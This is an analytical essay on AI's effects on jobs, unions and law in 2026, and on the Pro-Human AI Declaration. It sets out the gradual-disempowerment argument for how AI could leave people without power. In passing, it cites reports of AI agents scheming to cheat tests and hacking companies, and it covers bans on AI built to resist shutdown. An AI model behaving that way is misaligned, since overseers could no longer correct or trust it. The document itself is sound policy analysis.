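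NYSNA filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because the hospital gave 45 days' notice of the layoffs without holding the meeting first. In a second grievance, which Labor Notes reported in December, the nurses said they suspected managers of doing work that the contract reserves for union members. If they are right, Datavant's technology has not fully replaced the 12 nurses, because managers are doing some of their work.

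Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike" (*National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026)). The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) accuses the union of accepting a contract with no meaningful protection against job losses from AI. The site is hostile to the union's leaders, but it has identified a real weakness in the contract. A duty to meet does not in itself oblige the hospital to keep anyone, though Kalathil may be right that the hospital broke it.

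The hospital's claim of ignorance is probably the bigger problem for other unions. An employer that buys a service from a contractor can say it has not introduced AI, much as the German credit agency SCHUFA could say that the bank made the decision. A union could close this loophole by asking for a clause that applies whenever a contractor or any technology takes over members' work. It could also ask that the employer obtain a description of the technology before signing. The parties would then not need to argue about whether a program that sorts billing codes is AI.

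### California's laws on who may hold a job

Laws can protect people who have no union. In June 2026, Newsom signed AB 2148. Starting in 2027, it requires anyone California's public schools employ or contract to teach and support pupils to be a "natural person". Banchariya reports in *California passes law to ensure your child is taught* (2026) that the original bill would have banned AI and educational technology from public schools. The final law lets schools use AI, such as tutoring software, as a supplement.

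AB 2148 requires a person to hold the teaching position but not to do the teaching. It would not stop a school from seating 60 pupils in front of tutoring software with one teacher to supervise them. That teacher would resemble an official who signs decisions made by software. Protecting the teaching itself would require a rule on class sizes or on what a teacher must do in person, such as assessing pupils' work. Still, the law prevents the most extreme case, a classroom with no teacher, before any school has tried it.

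A professors' union supported a similar rule in California, where a bill to bar California State University from replacing faculty with generative AI was nearing the governor's desk in June 2026. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to do this. That can be an argument against the bill, since there is little harm to prevent. The faculty could answer that it is easier to keep a post than to restore one after the university has spent the salary on something else.

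A third aim is to protect professional judgement, which concerns workers' authority more than their numbers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the laws Newsom signed in September also limit how far AI can override workers. A nurse keeps control of her decisions if her hospital is not allowed to make her follow a program's advice. But the hospital might still employ fewer nurses, and at Montefiore the clause on clinical decisions did not save the 12 reviewers' jobs.

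Some professions have had this kind of protection for much longer. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent clients in court, so software cannot take over the core of a lawyer's work unless the rules change. These rules were meant to protect clients from incompetent advisers, but they also protect lawyers from competition. People will suspect other laws that reserve work for humans of protecting workers from competition too.

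### Notice when AI causes a mass layoff

SB 951, which Newsom signed on the same day as the No Robo Bosses Act, adds to the advance notice that California already requires larger employers to give of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. Under the law, the notice must include information about AI if AI or other automated technology wholly or substantially causes the displacement, Xinhua reports. The law does not protect any job or task. The same union federation sponsored both bills, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both on the same grounds.

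Suppose a company in Sacramento employs 400 people in its call centre. It installs software that answers a third of the calls, then dismisses 120 of the staff. The dismissal notice must now give AI as a cause, so staff, journalists and the state will know that AI played a part. The dismissed workers can use the notice period to look for work in occupations the same software is less likely to take over, and their union can ask other employers about their own plans.

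If the company instead stops hiring and waits two years for 120 people to leave, it dismisses nobody and owes no notice. The payroll records suggest that employers have mostly reacted to AI this way, so SB 951 will miss much of what researchers want to measure. It would also miss a case like Montefiore's, because California's notice law generally counts a layoff as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people.

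The employer also has to judge whether AI was a "substantial" cause. A company that fears bad publicity could blame weak demand instead. Others may overstate AI's role, because investors like to hear that a company is using it. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The notices will be more useful if the state compares them with other information, such as what the company has told shareholders about its savings.

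Disclosure could also cover hiring, at little cost. A large employer could report each year how many entry-level staff it hired in each occupation. Nobody would have to determine what caused a fall in hiring, and unions and researchers could look for patterns themselves.

### The cost of protecting tasks

Many economists would object that these rules make everyone else pay. Suppose a hypothetical hospital spends $1.44 million a year on 12 reviewers at $120,000 each, and software does the same work for $400,000. Keeping the reviewers costs an extra $1.04 million a year, enough to hire eight more nurses, which patients would probably prefer. The objection is even stronger where people now get no service. A rule that only lawyers may give legal advice does not help a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer, when software could have told her that her landlord had missed a deadline.

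Protection may also be unnecessary, because AI often takes over a task without eliminating the job. The Yale researchers cite radiologists, who are busier and better paid than ever although AI can already outperform doctors at parts of their work. A law reserving the reading of scans for people would not have been needed to protect radiologists' jobs, and it might have delayed diagnoses. For similar reasons, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts uneven effects and favors targeted policies over sweeping intervention.

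Unions reply first that the software does not do the same work. A nurse reviewing a file may notice that a doctor forgot to record a complication, which a program that only matches codes would miss. This is an empirical claim, and the experiments on human reviewers give reason not to assume it is true. Montefiore could test it by having nurses and the software review the same sample of files, then counting how many claims insurers refused in each case. If the software did as well, the argument from quality would fail for this task. It might still hold for teaching, because test scores leave out much of what a good teacher does for a child.

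Losing junior roles could also reduce quality in the longer term. The economist Claudia Sahm, cited by EconoTimes, asks where future senior staff will come from if these roles disappear. Each firm saves money by not training beginners and hopes to hire experienced people trained elsewhere. If all firms do this, in ten years there will be too few experienced people, including people who can check AI output. The market may fail here even by economists' own standards, and a subsidy for training places could address this without forbidding any use of AI.

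Contracts and notice laws do little about this problem, because they mainly help people who already have jobs. Unlike the 12 nurses, the 22-year-old whom nobody hired has no union, contract or grievance procedure. Minimum staffing rules, such as the television writers', may help her indirectly. But a union under pressure may protect its current members by agreeing that the employer will cut jobs only by not replacing people who leave, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

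A second reply concerns bargaining power. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. Irwin and Brown quote his reason: "Tighter job markets give workers options." A nurse who could easily find another job can refuse bad conditions, while someone living on a government payment has no employer to bargain with. Sperling would spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services, where needs are going unmet, rather than reserve tasks for people. This answers much of the objection about cost, since society would get both the cheaper paperwork and the extra carers. But governments would have to be able to tax those gains and willing to spend the money this way.

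The remaining dispute is over who receives the gains. The hospital could spend the $1.04 million in the example on ward nurses, but it could also use it to reduce a deficit or pay its executives more, and the software company will try to raise its price. The Montefiore nurses say that hospitals that sign contracts with AI companies put profits before patients (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*).

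Evidence on pay is thin and inconsistent. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was larger for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for top earners. On this evidence, employers are keeping the gains by holding down wages. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found effects on the hiring of young workers but little difference in pay. Their data cover only base salaries, not overtime, tips or bonuses, so they could have missed some of what the Apollo paper found.

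Workers could also take their share of AI's gains as free time. The draft resolution in Karamanli's report calls on governments to promote a fair division of those gains through collective bargaining, including shorter working hours, and to encourage schemes that give employees shares in their company. If a hospital with 600 nurses moved 12 reviewers to the wards instead of dismissing them, it could shorten everyone's 37.5-hour week by about 45 minutes without reducing care. The hospital would then save nothing on wages and would still have to pay for the software, so a union would need considerable strength to win such a deal.

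## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026: replacement as a question of power

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that an American coalition released on 4 March, reflects a fear that employers and governments will stop needing most people. People would then lose bargaining power, since a hospital, for example, bargains with its nurses because it needs them. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people as creators and carers, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles". It treats displacement from work and from decision-making as one problem because both would give more power to unaccountable institutions.

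### A meeting without the AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised the declaration. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in and found union officials, church leaders, conservative academics and progressive organisers. She dates the meeting to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives 26 to 28 January. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports that the coalition had written the text in several workshops and ratified it after gathering in New Orleans.

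The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. In 2017 the institute had taken the opposite approach with its Asilomar principles for AI research, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Both now run companies that compete to build the most powerful systems.

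Even the least popular principle won 94% approval from those present. That is remarkable for a group with such different politics, but the people most likely to object did not attend.

By late 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also signed, although people from the industry had no part in writing the text. The published list of organisations contains duplicates and many tiny firms, so the total is a poor measure of the coalition's strength.

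The signatures also commit people to less than they seem to. In the original document, only the institute signed the preamble, which contains the claim about replacement, while the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The institute at first listed the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as a signatory, but had to correct this because only the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed.

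Keeping such a coalition together may be harder than getting it to agree on a text. Humans First, one of the signatories, held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March. A month later it rebranded itself as "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

### What the principles leave out about work

The declaration has five themes:

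- **Keeping humans in charge.** People should be able to override AI systems and shut down powerful ones. Governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it.
- **Avoiding concentration of power.** There should be no AI monopolies or bailouts, and society should share the benefits broadly.
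- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies should not exploit children's attachment to chatbots, and should test chatbots for harm to mental health before releasing them.
- **Human agency and liberty.** AI should not restrict free speech or exploit data about people's emotions, and the law should not treat AI systems as persons.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Companies should be liable for harm, and executives should face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

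The principle on "meaningful human control" says that people should have the authority and capacity to understand and override AI. The phrase began in the campaign against autonomous weapons. The principle covers most of the conditions of meaningful oversight, but omits the time a reviewer needs and protection from an employer who punishes disagreement.

It also leaves open which people should have this control. Ministers and senior officials chose to automate Australia's welfare debts, and managers at naviHealth set the targets its nurses had to meet. People were in charge in both cases. Other principles deal with this problem more directly, especially the one that AI must not become a "liability shield" for those who use it.

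Only one of the 33 principles mentions work, and it holds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support. None of the 33 deals with wages, hiring, dismissal or bargaining. One principle requires AI systems that act as doctors, lawyers or therapists to fulfil the duties of those professions, which assumes that AI will do professional work. The nurses in the Bronx could not use any of these principles to keep their jobs. A likely reason for these omissions is that a coalition of unions, conservatives and business leaders could agree that replacing people is dangerous but not on how much power workers should have over employers.

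The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled the gap with a supplementary statement on the day of the release. The institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. It argues that workers should help decide when and how employers use AI, so that the technology does not displace them. It asks governments to strengthen collective bargaining, restrict harmful uses of AI at work, protect copyright, fund training designed around workers, and give workers a voice in research and development.

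Unlike many of the principles, these are policies a legislature could enact. But they are one signatory's demands, and the other signatories aren't bound by them. The supplement also doesn't settle what should happen if an employer consults workers and still wants to replace them.

### Why governments and firms might stop serving people

The declaration does not explain how losing jobs would lead to losing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this link in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

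They give two reasons why economies and governments usually produce at least some of what people want. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. The second, less visible, is that these institutions cannot run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its GDP. Companies must therefore pay people to work and make things that those people will buy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. This need gave even harsh rulers a reason to provide schools and extend some rights.

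If AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most tasks, a company that keeps its staff will lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that keeps human analysts and soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. The public can lose power this way without anyone intending it. As wages fall, households have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what households want, and strikes have no effect when employers no longer need the workers.

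The same shift weakens a government's financial reason to maintain public services. If €70 of every €100 in tax comes from workers' wages and spending, and €10 from AI companies, a government that lets schools and hospitals decay damages its own income. If those shares are reversed thirty years later, neglecting the schools costs the treasury little, and three AI companies could threaten to bankrupt the state by leaving. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil. They add that AI could help the police predict protests and stop them early, with fewer officers who might refuse orders.

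Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. Companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws would increase those profits. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. The researchers think disempowerment could become irreversible and even end in human extinction.

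The early steps of this argument are easier to support than the later ones. Competition pushes companies to cut labour costs, and historians have linked taxation and military service to political rights. But labour's share of income did not collapse during a century of earlier automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs because it may also take over the new tasks that displaced workers used to move into. So far, American employment data show an employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs. Nobody has yet measured a loss of political influence due to AI, though the paper proposes indicators such as labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. There is no comparable evidence for the step to extinction.

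If the argument is right, it gives a reason to keep people in public administration even where software makes fewer mistakes, provided those people are free to refuse an abusive order. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their remedies, but they expect it to be mainly a stopgap. Companies will try harder to get around such a rule the more money it costs them.

### Would votes, shares or laws be enough?

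People who do no paid work can still vote, as pensioners do, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could come to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' work would lose little by curbing their rights, though that doesn't mean it would choose to. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s, but it was a democracy before it had an oil industry, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Votes are most likely to protect people who use them while governments still need their labour.

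If every household held shares in AI companies, ownership might replace wages by providing an income and some say in how the companies are run. The paper argues that wealth does not guarantee influence when the economy changes quickly, and it cites England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Most households would start in a far weaker position than the aristocrats, because they own few shares or none.

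Someone, probably the state, would first have to give them a stake. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would reverse the relationship between taxpayers and government. Citizens would depend on the state for income, whereas a state funded by taxes depends on its citizens. A government that paid everyone €1,500 a month from a tax on AI, for example, could threaten to stop paying people who joined a protest. An independent fund that paid everyone by a fixed formula would make this harder, as long as the government obeyed the courts.

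Laws could also slow replacement, for example by taxing AI revenue or limiting what AI may decide. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will lobby for exemptions. They also argue that countries with strict limits may fall behind, which is why they consider international coordination necessary. AI companies make much the same argument about falling behind when they oppose regulation. Strict limits don't always hold a country back, since some of the world's richest countries have strong labour laws.

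Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people in such scenarios hardly react. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures that speed up replacement but neglect those that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Adoption will also proceed at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before the technology can replace most people.

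The unions' recent victories support Jedlička, since contracts and laws have already changed what some employers may do. But he also acknowledges that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived. Slow adoption gives people time to resist, but it may also hide the problem, especially if employers simply stop hiring. Workers have to strike before they are replaced, because afterwards they have no labour to withhold. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but also a reason to organise soon.

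### An 80% majority for a bundle of promises

The Future of Life Institute cites its *New Poll* (2026), which it commissioned with the firm Tavern Research, as evidence that the public shares the coalition's views. The pollsters surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February. They weighted the answers to match the electorate and gave a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

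The main question asked respondents to choose between two visions of AI. In statement A, AI helps people instead of replacing them and remains under human control. Society guards against concentrated power and protects children, relationships and privacy, and companies are accountable for the harm they cause. In statement B, AI progresses fast with few heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred A by 80% to 10%, with support from 89% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who voted for Trump.

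The margin is far too large to be a sampling error, but A contains at least six popular things, and a respondent could choose it for any one of them. A father who worries about his daughter's chatbot but would happily let software decide his tax refund would pick A. So would a warehouse worker who fears for her job and has no opinion on chatbots. The result therefore can't show how many people want humans to keep making decisions, or how many want employers to keep people in work.

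The poll also included narrower pairs:

| Option closer to the declaration | Support | Opposing option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | 77% | More independence for AI, for speed and scale | 11% |
| Prevent monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | Accept concentration as natural | 16% |
| Protect relationships, with extra protection for children | 73% | Allow AI tutors, coaches and companions if users want them | 15% |
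| AI builders are responsible for harms | 72% | Limit accountability to real negligence and fraud | 15% |

These results are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that the 80% came from concern about children alone. But each option still combines several ideas, and none includes a trade-off. Voters might answer differently if a human decision on a benefit claim took three weeks longer, or if keeping clerical staff made hospital treatment more expensive. Replacement is the declaration's central theme, but none of the results in the institute's summary concerns whether an employer should keep a worker whom software could replace.

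The poll's timing also limits its value. The coalition had finished its principles three weeks earlier, so the public had no part in choosing them. A more useful survey would present one promise to each of several random groups, along with what people would have to give up for it, to find out which promises they still care about.

### A moratorium, an encyclical and appeals to the UN

Other campaigners have gone further than the declaration. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt to developing, deploying and selling "frontier AI", meaning advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In their statement, which appears in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts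 in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they also ask investors to stop financing such models. The groups, which work on subjects from digital rights to labour and the environment, count the loss of entry-level jobs among the harms AI already causes.

The moratorium would end once five conditions are met. Independent assessors must certify models against international safety and human rights standards before release. Companies must disclose what they spend on safety and report serious incidents. They must also prevent harm throughout their supply chains and face civil and criminal liability if they fail. Governments must ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement too fast for people to contain. Critical sectors such as health and finance must have strict controls on AI.

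The declaration would prohibit superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and any AI designed to be able to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The moratorium is broader and would also affect jobs, because it would cover frontier models in general, including those that companies sell today. But it would not have stopped Robodebt or the Dutch childcare model, because agencies can wrong claimants with software that is not frontier AI. Employers can also displace staff with such software.

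Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). In July, Nobel laureates met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo and signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The organisers presented the meeting as following from the encyclical. Catholic teaching gives campaigners an argument that is missing from the theory of gradual disempowerment. If people matter because of their dignity, as John Paul II argued about workers in 1981, then society owes them respect even when nobody needs their labour. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, but it gives a powerful employer less reason to comply than a strike would.

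In April 2026, the international union confederation ITUC, its network of labour lawyers and two digital rights groups, Foxglove and Derechos Digitales, sent a joint submission to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN process that first met in Geneva that July. According to Derechos Digitales' summary, *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they want decent work standards, human oversight, limits on harms such as workplace surveillance, and a real role for workers and unions in decisions about AI. Their demands are close to those in the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement and much more specific about work than the declaration.

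Two coalitions from Africa, Asia and Latin America told the UN that power is already concentrated. In a statement quoted in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they complain that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The idea that governments could live on taxes from AI may therefore fail outside those two countries. If a call centre in Manila closes because its American clients have switched to software from California, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and may have no way to tax the software company. Its government would then need its workers less but have no new income to support them.

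### Future superintelligence or present harm

Campaigners disagree about whether to focus on AI systems that may one day escape human control or on the harm that people and companies already do with AI. The dispute became prominent in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who then founded his own AI company. Some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter distracted from exploited workers and biased systems, and made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

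Part of the disagreement is about facts. If superintelligence is near and nobody can control it, preventing it matters more than almost any other reform, because a mistake might be permanent. If it is distant or impossible, campaigners are spending scarce money and political attention on the wrong problem. The fear has become harder to dismiss in 2026. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three American state laws, cited reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat tests and hacked real companies, and called this a "warning shot". Such incidents show that developers sometimes fail to control the systems they already have, though they do not show that superintelligence is coming.

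Heads of AI companies now also warn about their technology. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and Altman supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). But many rights groups suspect that large companies would shape any resulting rules to keep out competitors. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, doubts almost everything these executives say but takes seriously their warning that AI is dangerous. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies or harm open source models.

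The two groups also tend to ask different people to act. A ban on superintelligence binds a few developers, while a campaign against present harm may have to change the conduct of thousands of employers, agencies and armies. For example, Access Now's *AI Action Summit* describes a campaign by more than 200 organisations and individuals who want governments to stop using AI to choose military targets, because they believe it leads people to rubber-stamp killings. An off-switch would not solve that problem, since the commanders want the system to run.

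The positions have moved closer together. The groups behind the moratorium mention both existential danger and lost jobs, and want independent assessment and legal liability, which would help with either. Work on one concern has not clearly crowded out work on the other. California, for example, passed a frontier safety law in 2025 and its laws on AI in the workplace a year later. But a state with limited money still has to choose. If it hires ten inspectors, they can test new models or investigate dismissals, and few people are qualified to do both.

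### What governments have taken up

No government has adopted the moratorium or the declaration's ban on superintelligence, but world leaders called for pacing and coordination at the UN in September. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Such a framework would need to verify that every company had slowed down, and governments have not yet agreed on how to do this.

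Governments have been more willing to accept general language on human oversight. According to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*, the Coalition, a group of governments, asked the UN dialogue for "meaningful human oversight", human rights assessments and access to remedies. It also named harms to workers among the risks. The statement does not oblige any member to change its laws.

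The declaration has had few visible effects on legislation. Some of its principles resemble rules that unions won separately, such as California's ban on tools that infer workers' emotions. Florida's governor has told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Protecting children is probably the easiest part of the programme for politicians to adopt, since it divides the coalition least and costs employers almost nothing.

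The Trump administration has intervened more forcefully in the release of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting some systems and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials exercised this human control over AI with little public scrutiny, whereas the declaration's signatories want major decisions about AI to have democratic support.
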